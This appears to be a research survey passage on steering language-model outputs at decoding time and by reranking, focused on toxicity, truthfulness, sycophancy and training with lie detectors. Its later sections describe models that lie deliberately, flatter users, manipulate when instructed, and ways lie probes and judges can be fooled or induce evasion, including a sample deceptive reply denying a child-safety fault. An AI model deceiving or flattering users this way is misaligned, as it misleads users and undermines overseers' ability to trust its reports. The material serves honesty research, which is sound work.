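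Looking ahead matters most when the attribute appears late, as a rhyme does. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. To rhyme with "fear", FUDGE produced "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Without "pretty", the rhyme would have come two syllables too early. FUDGE met all three conditions in 44 per cent of cases, a fine-tuned GPT-2 in 21 per cent, and PPLM never. But PPLM's failure may have little to do with foresight, since its probes for metre and rhyme were very poor.

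The topic experiment tests foresight more directly. One baseline considers only the next token and adds a fixed bonus to each word on a topic list. Annotators found 49 per cent of its passages on topic, against 75 per cent for FUDGE, and rated their fluency at 2.50 out of 5, against 4.21 for FUDGE. One FUDGE passage about space mentions "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" is not on the topic list, but it makes the listed word "Earth" more likely a few words later. In a separate comparison with PPLM without reranking, 74 per cent of FUDGE's passages were on topic, against 45 per cent of PPLM's. FUDGE generated all 420 passages in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

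Dishonesty can also appear late in a reply. Suppose a chatbot's replies about the anxiety supplement open with either "Many buyers" or "The trials", and that 80 per cent of the "Many buyers" replies go on to mislead, against 10 per cent of the others. Neither opening is false, so a classifier that judges only the fragment would not penalise either. A FUDGE classifier, which predicts whether the complete reply will be honest, would score the openings at 0.2 and 0.9 and steer the reply before anything misleading is written. Training it would require a large set of complete replies with reliable honesty labels, preferably replies written by the model it steers.

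PPLM damaged the content of the booking assistant's replies, but in a translation test FUDGE preserved the content, though it changed the style only a little. When FUDGE steered a Spanish-English translation model towards formal English, the average formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and overlap with reference translations (the BLEU score) rose from 17.0 to 18.0. Rewriting the finished translations with a separate style model raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.9, because much of the meaning was lost.

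### GeDi and DExperts: comparing two models

GeDi obtains its classifier from a language model trained on labelled text, with a code at the start of each text that gives its label. Such a model can predict the next token as if the text were positive, or as if it were negative. Krause and colleagues run it once each way and apply Bayes' rule:

p(a | text) = P₊^(1/t) / (P₊^(1/t) + P₋^(1/t))

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the text under the two labels, and t is its length in tokens. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes two passes, while an ordinary classifier of the same size would need one pass per candidate token.

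The division also removes whatever the two labels have in common. In a toy example from the paper, a model trained on film reviews continues "The party was". It gives "cinematic" a probability of 0.2 under both labels, so the word scores a neutral 0.5. "Amazing" has a probability of 0.09 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative label, so it scores 0.9. These scores leave out the exponent 1/t. GeDi can therefore make a story more cheerful without turning it into a film review. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from the review model, the stories did turn into film reviews.

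The exponent 1/t keeps the score from reaching 0 or 1 for every candidate in a long text. It also weakens the influence of each new token as the text grows, which is one reason GeDi's control strengths look so large (30 for sentiment and 150 for topics).

GeDi raised the time per token on a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds, while PPLM took 3.1 seconds. Krause and colleagues had both methods continue the openings of book chapters, and an independent classifier found the intended sentiment in 100 per cent of GeDi's positive texts and 98 per cent of its negative ones, compared with 66 and 62 per cent for PPLM. Besides reweighting candidate tokens, GeDi filters out those with low attribute scores, and much of its control comes from this filter. At roughly equal perplexity, the filter alone reached 95 per cent, while reweighting alone reached 86 per cent even at a strength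 of 600.

DExperts does without a classifier. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 on text that has the attribute (the expert) and another on text that lacks it (the anti-expert). They then work with logits, the raw scores that a model exponentiates and normalises to get probabilities. With z for the base model's logits and z⁺ and z⁻ for the other two, the steered logits are

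z + w · (z⁺ − z⁻), or equivalently p · (p⁺ / p⁻)^w before normalisation

When candidate tokens differ only slightly, GeDi's formula approximately raises the same kind of ratio as DExperts to the power w(1 − q)/t, where q is the current estimated probability that the text has the attribute and t is the text's length in tokens. GeDi's steering therefore weakens as the text gets longer or more clearly has the attribute, while DExperts steers equally strongly at every token.

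DExperts limits the loss of fluency with a cut-off. Before adding the correction, it keeps only the base model's most probable tokens, which together make up 90 per cent of the probability, so that no control strength can bring back the improbable ones.

Liu and colleagues tested detoxification on 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM), with 25 continuations per prompt. They scored toxicity with Google's Perspective API, an automatic classifier.

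| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

About 650 toxic comments were enough training data to bring DExperts to roughly GeDi's level. For detoxification, the anti-expert also worked fairly well alone, with the base model taking the expert's place, but it did not for sentiment. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, DExperts produced positive text in 36 per cent of cases, and the anti-expert alone in only 4 per cent. Avoiding toxic text is enough because non-toxic text can be about almost anything, whereas text that avoids being negative is not necessarily positive. This matters for anti-experts built to be untruthful, because ruling out one false answer still leaves many others.

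### Attribute collapse

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Air-Decoding*, describe "attribute collapse", in which fluency drops rapidly above a critical control strength and the text becomes unusable. They trace it to an imbalance between words that carry the attribute and words that keep the sentence fluent. They illustrate this with the choice of the next word after "The painting" when the attribute is positive sentiment.

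| Next word | Probability in positive text | Probability in negative text | Attribute score | Score after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.667 |
| of | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.46 |

The attribute score is the first probability divided by the sum of the two, so "good" gets 0.10/0.11. The score is 2.4 times as high for "good" as for "of", even though "The painting of" is a natural beginning and "The painting good" is not. Each unit of control strength multiplies the odds of "good" relative to "of" by 2.4. If the base model gives "of" a probability of 0.2 and "good" a probability of 0.0001, "good" becomes the more likely word at a strength of about 9.

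Air-Decoding, their remedy, replaces each probability p with −1/ln p before computing the score. For "good", 0.10 becomes 0.434 and 0.01 becomes 0.217, so the score is 0.434/(0.434 + 0.217) = 0.667. For "of", the two values are 0.285 and 0.334, so the score is 0.46. "Good" still scores higher than "of", but the ratio between their scores falls from 2.4 to 1.45, and "good" now overtakes "of" at a strength of about 21.

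For this pair of words, rebalancing has the same effect as lowering the strength by 58 per cent. Its effect on rare words is more useful. A word with a probability of 0.00001 in positive text and 0.000001 in negative text originally scores 0.909, the same as "good", because the ratio is also ten to one. After rebalancing, it scores only 0.545, close to neutral. Zhong and colleagues leave open why their method works, but this is probably part of the reason, since collapsed text is full of rare words strongly associated with the target attribute. For example, one of GeDi's positive film texts contains the phrase "Enchantment of enchanting Art Deco enchanting enchanting".

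The comparison of the methods used GPT-2 and the 15 openings from the PPLM experiments, with 50 positive and 50 negative texts per opening. A separate classifier measured accuracy, and three annotators rated 100 texts per method from 1 to 5.

| Method | Accuracy | Perplexity | Human rating: sentiment | Human rating: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 69.1% | 34.9 | 2.54 | 3.56 |
| GeDi | 94.2% | 169.9 | 3.38 | 2.60 |
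| DExperts | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.51 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 26.7 | 4.03 | 3.96 |

The last three methods are within three points of each other in accuracy, but the annotators saw clear differences between them, even in how well the texts expressed the sentiment. The classifier evidently labels a string of positive words as a positive text.

The table probably makes GeDi look worse than it is. Zhong and colleagues ran it at a strength of 160. Krause and colleagues used less than a fifth of that strength for sentiment and measured perplexities of 17.3 for positive text and 26.7 for negative text, though on a larger GPT-2 and with longer prompts. Zhong and colleagues also ran DExperts with a looser cut-off than its designers recommend, keeping the top 200 tokens instead of the top 90 per cent of the probability. With the stricter cut-off, Liu and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between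 sentiment and fluency up to a strength of 3.4. Fluency can collapse under these methods, but the point at which it does depends heavily on the settings.

A fixed strength also ignores that some positions in a sentence leave more room for choice than others. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, set the strength anew at each token, using entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. They raise the base model's probability to the power m and the classifier's to the power w · n, where

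m = 1 + 1/(1 + entropy of the base model's top candidates)

n = 1 + 1/(1 + entropy of the classifier's scores for them)

When the base model is nearly certain of the next word, m approaches 2 and grammar takes priority. When many words would fit, m falls towards 1 and the classifier has more influence. On DialoGPT, entropy averaged 3.0 for prepositions and 5.0 for adjectives, so the extra control falls mostly on words that carry meaning. The adjustment is modest because m and n both stay between 1 and 2, so the balance between them can shift by at most a factor of two either way.

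Shin and colleagues compared accuracy only after tuning each method until its grammar score matched that of unsteered text. This is a fair test, because any of these methods can become more accurate by producing worse text. On dialogue replies that had to express a given emotion, ECO decoding raised accuracy from 77.0 to 81.0 per cent for FUDGE and from 79.9 to 82.8 per cent for Director, which builds the classifier into the language model.

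### What the toxicity scores missed

Collapsed text is at least easy to recognise. Two studies of detoxification found damage that readers of the output could easily miss.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind removed toxic documents from the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered its outputs with a classifier, and steered it with PPLM. They used the Perspective API to score 25 continuations of each harmless prompt. The three methods together cut the share of these prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 44 to 1 per cent. Human raters agreed that the methods made the text less toxic, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the texts that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2 per cent of the flagged texts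 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether lowering the scores further would make the text any less toxic to human readers or only worsen the side effects.

The same filtering made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, more so for some kinds of text than others. Before filtering, it predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, its predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the researchers call white-aligned English. Raters still judged the generated text almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before, with differences of at most 4 per cent.

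Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how the damage grows with control strength. They computed a steered GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets written by people. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 for white-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mention a minority identity. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalents in white-aligned English. As they raised GeDi's strength, the ratio climbed to almost 400. They used a strength of 0.3 in their main comparison because the default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite. Some of the overall increase comes from applying classifiers trained on website comments to tweets, but that does not readily explain why perplexity rises so much more for African-American English.

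Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so classifiers learn to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. Stronger steering then magnifies the error, as it did with the classifier's mistake about nonsense in the first section's toy example.

Average perplexity is a poor way to detect this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it raises the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by at most −ln(ε)/n on a text of n tokens. A filter that accepted only one in a hundred texts about actresses would raise the perplexity of a 100-token text about them by less than 5 per cent, even though it would remove almost all such texts from the output.

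A lie detector can learn the same kind of shortcut. If many of the lies in its training data are denials of knowledge, it may give a low honesty score to every "I don't have any information about that", including the honest ones. Strong steering would then push the model to answer when it doesn't know, and the detector would record an improvement. A second classifier offers little protection if its training labels have the same bias. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with one toxicity classifier and scored them with another, and the share of false alarms still rose. Finding such errors requires people to judge separately each kind of text that the classifier might mistake for the attribute.

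### Logit-level control in 2025 and 2026

These methods have had mixed results in later tests on larger models. *UniDetox* (2025), which detoxifies models with synthetic text distilled from GPT-2, reports that DExperts' results varied more than its own across three models of about seven billion parameters. ECO decoding still helped on the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, but its gain on the emotion task shrank, with the score rising only from 75.4 to 75.7 per cent. The gain was larger, at 2.7 points, on a second dataset of conversations about bookings. Asking Llama 2 for the emotion in the prompt scored 76.3 per cent on the emotion task, with slightly worse grammar. A prompt may therefore be enough when the attribute is simple and the model follows instructions.

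*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained classifier with a table of word statistics. Its method, SWAI, scores each token by how much more often it occurs in texts with the attribute than in other texts, with a correction for rare tokens. At each step, SWAI takes the base model's 100 most probable candidates and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest scores. This multiplies the odds of a boosted token against any token without the boost by e^1.5, about 4.5, so no word can gain the overwhelming advantage that "good" has over "of" at a high exponent.

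In one test, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters had to write news articles at one of three reading levels, and GPT-4o judged the results. SWAI matched the intended level in 84.5 per cent of cases, GeDi in 39.0 and DExperts in 35.1. Guessing would score about 33, so the older methods seem to have hardly steered the model, perhaps because they suit a contrast between two classes better than a choice of three. The gap was narrower on politeness, where SWAI scored 77.2 per cent and DExperts 68.8. DExperts also had lower perplexity there (15.6 against 25.9). Prompting alone scored 37.1 per cent on reading level and 56.7 on politeness, but this version of Llama had not been trained to follow instructions.

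An and colleagues also ran the control missing from PPLM's detoxification test. Shuffling the scores among the tokens, with everything else unchanged, lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 points. Using the table for advanced texts lowered accuracy on elementary texts from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent. The improvement therefore comes from the word statistics, not from disturbing the output in general. Too much strength reduces accuracy here too, in this case when the bonus rises above 1.5.

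SWAI is designed only for properties of how a model writes, not what it writes about. Honesty doesn't fit this restriction, because a table with a single score for "positive" adjusts the word by the same amount whether "The trials were positive" is honest or a lie. A correction for honesty has to change with the context, as does one computed by comparing two models that differ in truthfulness.

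## Choosing more truthful words and answers: contrasting models and reranking

To make text more truthful, researchers have used the same model comparison as DExperts but replaced the toxic anti-expert with an untruthful one. Others rerank finished answers by how honest they seem, without changing how the model chooses words.

### Subtracting an untruthful model

Induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD) begins by making a copy of the model worse. Researchers fine-tune the copy on false statements or prompt it to hallucinate, as *DHI* (2026) explains, and then penalise the tokens that the copy prefers:

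p_steered ∝ p · (p / p_untruthful)^w

*HICD* (2025) writes the same formula in logarithms. It is the DExperts formula with the base model in the expert's place.

Suppose that after "The trials were", the base model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 and "negative" 0.4, while the untruthful copy gives them 0.8 and 0.1. At w = 1, "positive" scores 0.5 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.31 and "negative" scores 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6. If the choice is only between these two words, the chance of "negative" rises from 44 to 84 per cent.

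Later variants differ mainly in how they degrade the copy. HICD disperses its attention. DHI trains it on factual text with an altered training objective, which avoids the need to collect false text. DeCoRe masks the attention components that retrieve information from earlier text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods that covers DeCoRe, lists all such work under hallucination, and the methods target factual errors rather than lying.

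### DoLa: subtracting an early layer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, found a way to do without the second model. The step that turns the last layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities also works, roughly, on earlier layers. When a model has to name the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" has a similar probability at many layers, while the correct "Olympia" gains probability only in the later ones. DoLa therefore favours tokens whose probability has grown:

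p_DoLa ∝ q_final / q_early, for tokens with q_final ≥ 0.1 · max q_final

The other tokens get a probability of zero. For each token, DoLa chooses the early layer, from a preset range, whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. Picking a layer at random instead gave worse results than ordinary decoding.

The cut-off keeps the text fluent. Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" 0.5, "Olympia" 0.3 and a stray token 0.0001, and the early layer gives them 0.5, 0.05 and 0.000001. The ratios of final to early probability are 1, 6 and 100, so without a cut-off the stray token would get most of the probability. With the cut-off, any token below a tenth of the top probability, here 0.05, drops out, and "Olympia" gets 6/7 of the probability. The cut-off also keeps the contrast from changing easy words, those to which the final layer gives more than 10/11 of the probability, because no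 other word can then reach a tenth of the top probability. Most grammatical words are easy in this sense, and Chuang and colleagues saw no loss of grammar. They did see more repeated sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, and added a penalty on repetition.

They tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of models, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. A fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. DoLa raised the share of answers that were both by 12 to 17 percentage points at every size, and decoding took at most 8 per cent longer. The results for the 33-billion-parameter model show where such a gain can come from. In these results, plain contrastive decoding means subtracting the scores of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA.

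| Decoding method | Truthful | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Plain contrastive | 81.5% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 62.7% |
| DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |

(The 36.7 per cent is simply 81.5 per cent of 45.0 per cent. The other rows seem to count individual answers, and on that basis plain contrastive decoding would score nearer 27.)

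The prompt offered "I have no comment" as a reply, and that reply counts as truthful. Plain contrastive decoding looks the most truthful because it refuses to answer most of the questions. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model follows the prompt better than the smaller one, so subtracting the smaller model's predictions makes the stock reply more likely. DoLa's truthfulness fell at this model size, but it scored well on the combined measure because it answered more often. Asked about the effects of red shoes, the unsteered model replied that it had no comment, while DoLa answered that they make it harder to hide. On the smallest model, which seldom refused, DoLa raised truthfulness from 30.4 to 42.1 per cent.

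On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the size of the improvement depends on the measure. The share of questions on which the best answer ranked first rose from 25.6 to 32.2 per cent for the smallest model and changed by about a point or less for the others. The share of probability on true answers rose by 13 to 23 points at every model size. Chuang and colleagues consider the first measure more prone to fluctuation. But the contrast changes the scale of the scores, which affects the second measure even when the order of the answers stays the same, so its larger gains may be partly an artefact.

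These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. DoLa cannot correct misinformation that a model, old or new, learned in training.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence is less favourable. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examines models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. It concludes that contrastive decoding does not reduce this error and that the reported gains come from a change in decoding behaviour. It recommends comparing such methods with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and with controls that have the same form but no meaningful contrast. The finding about images may not hold for text, but the recommendation applies to both.

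The test closest to dishonesty is about flattery. Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, asked models whether a review was positive or negative and added a misleading hint. On film reviews, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was right 93.3 per cent of the time without a hint. When the user added "I'm pretty sure it's positive" to a negative review, or the reverse, accuracy fell to 36.0 per cent. The model could evidently classify most of these reviews, so many of the errors would probably count as lies under the MASK benchmark's definition, which compares answers with and without pressure.

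Their remedy has the model rewrite the question in neutral terms and then contrasts the two versions:

p_steered ∝ p_neutral · (p_neutral / p_misleading)^w

With w = 1 and a cut-off of 0.2 in place of DoLa's 0.1, accuracy recovered to 91.8 per cent. In a harder variant, the question cited invented details of the review as evidence for the wrong answer. Shangguan and colleagues compared several remedies for this on restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp:

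| Method (Llama 2, 7B) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original question, no invented details | 97.25% |
| Question with three invented details | 57.10% |
| The same, asking the model to think twice | 48.30% |
| The same, with plain contrastive decoding | 51.80% |
| The same, with DoLa | 57.00% |
| Neutral rewrite alone | 75.55% |
| Neutral rewrite plus contrast | 76.65% |

Neither DoLa nor plain contrastive decoding helped. The neutral rewrite accounts for 18.5 of the 19.6 points gained, and the contrast adds the other 1.1, or 22 reviews out of 2,000. For the strongest model in the study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the full method lowered accuracy on film reviews with an invented detail from 87.3 to 85.6 per cent. Shangguan and colleagues also report gains on TruthfulQA for three models, but do not show how much the neutral wording would have achieved alone.

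Rewriting the prompt is therefore a strong baseline when the pressure comes from the user's wording. It would help little with a model instructed to sell a product no matter what, because the pressure then comes from the task itself.

Researchers do not seem to have tested contrastive decoding on deliberate lies, and the formulas give reason to doubt that it would work. ICD corrects a token only where the base model and the untruthful copy disagree, so it would be weakest when the base model lies most like the copy. If the base model is lying and both models give "positive" a probability of 0.8 and "negative" 0.1, the ratio is 1 for both words and the correction vanishes at any strength.

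DoLa could even make a lie more likely. Suppose a model works out the true answer in its middle layers but replaces it with a lie near the end, so that the lie's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and the truth's falls from 0.7 to 0.3. The ratio of final to earlier probability is then 6 for the lie and 0.43 for the truth, so DoLa raises the odds of the lie from 2:1 to about 14:1. Whether models lie this way is an empirical question, but DoLa relies on later layers being more truthful, and a deliberate lie may well violate that assumption.

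### Best-of-n and its limit on drift

Reranking avoids these problems because it doesn't change the token probabilities. Its usual form, best-of-n, samples n replies to the same prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. Each reply is an ordinary sample from the base model, so it is as fluent as the model's usual text.

One can also say how far selection moves the output. Rank each possible reply by u, the share of the base model's replies that score below it. For a single random reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density n · u^(n−1), and the KL divergence from the base model is

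∫ n u^(n−1) · log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The first term comes from the factor n. The second comes from the average of log u, which is −1/n for the best of n candidates. The formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats for 16 candidates and only 5.9 nats for 1,000.

Many papers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer rates 1 higher. Selection can at most make 1 certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as more samples are drawn. The bound is close when every possible reply is improbable, which is usually the case for long replies. They also show that the selected reply scores higher than a fresh sample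 at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94 per cent for n = 16.

The bound holds for any scorer, however bad. Reranking also doesn't make text collapse as strong token reweighting does, because it can only choose among replies the model writes. Best-of-n can therefore raise the probability of any particular text at most n-fold. If the base model follows "The painting" with "good" once in 10,000 samples, choosing among 16 replies raises that to at most 16 in 10,000. By contrast, the attribute scores in the previous section made "good" the more likely word at a strength of about 9.

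Selection can still favour bad text that the base model writes often. In the toy example of the first section, one answer in ten was nonsense, and the honesty classifier scored it above the truth. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one is nonsense is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81 per cent, and the reranker would choose nonsense whenever it appeared. The divergence would be 1.49 nats, well within the bound. Reranking protects fluency because capable models rarely write broken text, but it does not offer the same protection against evasive or subtly misleading replies, which may be common.

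### When honest replies are rare

The same dependence on the base model limits what an honesty filter can achieve. Suppose a filter passes 95 per cent of honest replies and 20 per cent of lies. If 20 per cent of a model's replies are honest, the honest share among those that pass is

0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.19 / 0.35 = 54 per cent

If only 1 per cent are honest, the same filter produces

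0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.20) = 0.0095 / 0.2075 = 5 per cent

In both cases the filter multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Drawing more samples yields more replies that pass, but the honest share among them stays at 5 per cent. To raise that share to half from a base rate of 1 per cent, the filter would have to pass fewer than one lie in a hundred while still passing 95 per cent of honest replies.

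A graded score can work better than a pass mark if almost all of the highest-scoring replies are honest. If some lies also get top scores, a larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include such a lie. A detector's average accuracy is a poor guide to this, since best-of-n depends on the highest scores.

Average accuracy can also mislead because reranking compares answers to the same prompt, so only differences between those answers matter. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tests a probe for correct answers on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, the probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. But on a further 1,164 questions, the model's confidence in its tokens, combined with simple facts about the question, predicted correctness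 about as well, so the probe may partly have been recognising hard questions. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe still scored the right one higher 74 per cent of the time, though on only 73 pairs.

A lie probe has the same problem. If it has learned to recognise prompts that invite lying, as Goyal and colleagues suspect of theirs, it can reach a high AUROC on a mixed test set and still be useless for reranking, because every candidate reply to a given prompt gets the same bonus or penalty. Researchers who plan to rerank should measure how often the probe ranks an honest reply above a dishonest reply to the same prompt.

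Kirin also used a probe to choose among a small model's finished answers. The probe beat random choice, but surface features, such as an answer's length and the model's token confidence, did about as well. Steering generation along directions taken from the probes failed, as did the other attempts to make the model write better answers.

### Selecting against flattery

The clearest experiment on reranking for something close to honesty is by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Companies train chat models with the help of a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a reply, and people often rate agreement highly. Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe on the reward model's hidden states to recognise sycophancy, then subtracted its score S from the reward R:

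R̂ = R − λS

They set λ so that, across replies to the same prompt, the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward. The reward therefore had more influence than the penalty, and this discourages replies that avoid flattery but are poor in other ways.

The probe's first training set had about 100 examples, all opinion questions, where agreeing with the user counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on this set penalised all agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions with known answers, where only agreeing with a false claim counted as sycophantic, and two sets of open-ended replies. The final probe classified 94 per cent of held-out examples correctly.

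For the test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems. The user either gave no opinion of the poem or said that they really liked or really disliked it. GPT-4 judged how often stating an opinion made the comments more positive than when the user gave none. Papadatos and Freedman call the difference between the rates for "like" and "dislike" the positivity gap. A model that ignores the user's opinion would have a gap of about zero.

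They then selected the best of up to 32 comments. When they ranked the comments by the ordinary reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the gap widened as the number of candidates grew. It narrowed when they included the probe's penalty. Because the candidates were the same, the difference in sycophancy came only from the scoring. A developer who reranks for helpfulness may therefore be adding flattery without noticing.

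The unmodified reward was harmful only in some cases. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model trained only on synthetic preferences, selecting by the unmodified reward already narrowed the gap, and adding the penalty narrowed it further.

A smaller gap also does not necessarily mean that the comments are more honest. In the poem examples, the probe's training data paired flattering or harsh comments with neutral ones, so the probe may have learned only to favor a neutral tone. Bland comments on every poem would close the gap without giving users the model's assessment of the poem. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the selected comments were accurate or useful, and a poem has no correct rating to check them against.

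### Reranking corrections

The most developed system of this kind for factual errors comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks the model in a separate prompt whether to keep, retract or correct it. The model writes up to 32 responses, additional probes score them, and the system can insert the best one into the text.

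Together with training that used the same probe scores as a reward, this made hallucinations 58 per cent less likely. Prasad and colleagues divide the total into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.
- 13 points came from responses that resolved the flagged errors.
- 35 points came from placing those responses in the text, which made the claims that followed more accurate.

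Removing the reranking step, which chose among 32 candidates, weakened the result only slightly. The larger effect suggests that a correction can help more when the model reads it before continuing than when the system only repairs the finished answer. The probes are also about 90 times cheaper to run than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, the grader whose verdicts they imitate.

This system addresses the model's mistakes, but a model that lies on purpose may not cooperate when asked to correct itself. No study seems to have reranked a model's replies with a lie detector and then counted deliberate lies. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) uses a lie detector to label replies for training, not to choose among finished ones.

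### Showing the judge an honest alternative

Another way to improve the choice is to make the replies easier to score. Misleading truths and selective evidence are hard to spot in a single reply, because every statement in it can be true. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, propose JUSSA, a method that uses a steering vector to produce a more honest version of the reply and shows both versions to a judge model. The user never sees the steered version, so it only has to be good enough for comparison.

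*Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty* reports an experiment that trained a steering vector on a single example and tested it on 300 poems. The two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 wrote comments on the poems, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged them for sycophancy. The judge identified sycophancy correctly 42 per cent of the time when it saw one comment, and 77 per cent when it also saw the steered alternative. It reached 89 per cent with the comment that Gemma wrote on the same poem from a prompt that left out the user's opinion.

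That last figure is consistent with Shangguan and colleagues' result that the plain reply is the better comparison when one can remove the pressure from the prompt, which leaves steering useful for cases where one can't. The published comparison doesn't include an unsteered second reply to the same loaded prompt. That control would show how much of the gain comes from the vector and how much from having any alternative reply.

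Eshuijs and colleagues also wrote 40 questions for each of 13 kinds of manipulation, including cherry-picked evidence, omission and invented expert consensus. They told Gemma in the prompt how to manipulate. When a user asked how to improve an academic essay, Gemma's reply subtly promoted reliance on AI assistance. The judge rated the reply's manipulation at 3 when it saw the reply alone and at 7 when it also saw the steered version. A vector trained on one example of false credentials raised these manipulation scores in nearly all the other categories.

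It also raised the scores of ordinary replies, though by less. A uniform rise could leave the rankings unchanged in a reranker that compares replies to the same prompt, but it would make a filter with a fixed threshold reject more honest replies. Eshuijs and colleagues used the judge only to evaluate replies, and all the manipulation in their dataset was instructed. They say that manipulation that arises without a prompt is the most interesting case to study next, but that realistic examples are very hard to find.

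## Training with a lie detector: when a KL penalty keeps the model honest

A reranker has to run a lie detector on several candidates for every reply. If developers use the detector during training instead, they don't need to run it afterward, and the finished model generates only one candidate per reply. But training may also reinforce the lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) measured when this happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Some of their models became more honest than before training, while others lied in nine replies out of ten.

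### How the detector enters the training data

Judges who compare replies to train a chat model may prefer a plausible lie if they don't check the facts. Experts would notice the lie, but having them review every reply would cost too much. Cundy and Gleave's procedure, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), sends experts only the replies that a detector flags.

To test it, they had several commercial language models write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each conversation includes facts in a system prompt, a user's question, and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the system prompt records that a fault in an app's filter exposed children to unsuitable content. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the fault, and the deceptive one denies that there were any incidents. A reply counts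 as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the context, so the study provides little evidence about replies that are true but misleading.

The detector is a logistic-regression probe that reads the middle-layer hidden state of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of the reply. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5 per cent of the data and reached an AUROC of 0.993. Its detection rate, the share of lies it catches, depends on the threshold. It caught about 68 per cent of lies when it flagged one honest reply in 1,000, about 91 per cent when it flagged one in 100, and more than 99 per cent only when it flagged over one in ten.

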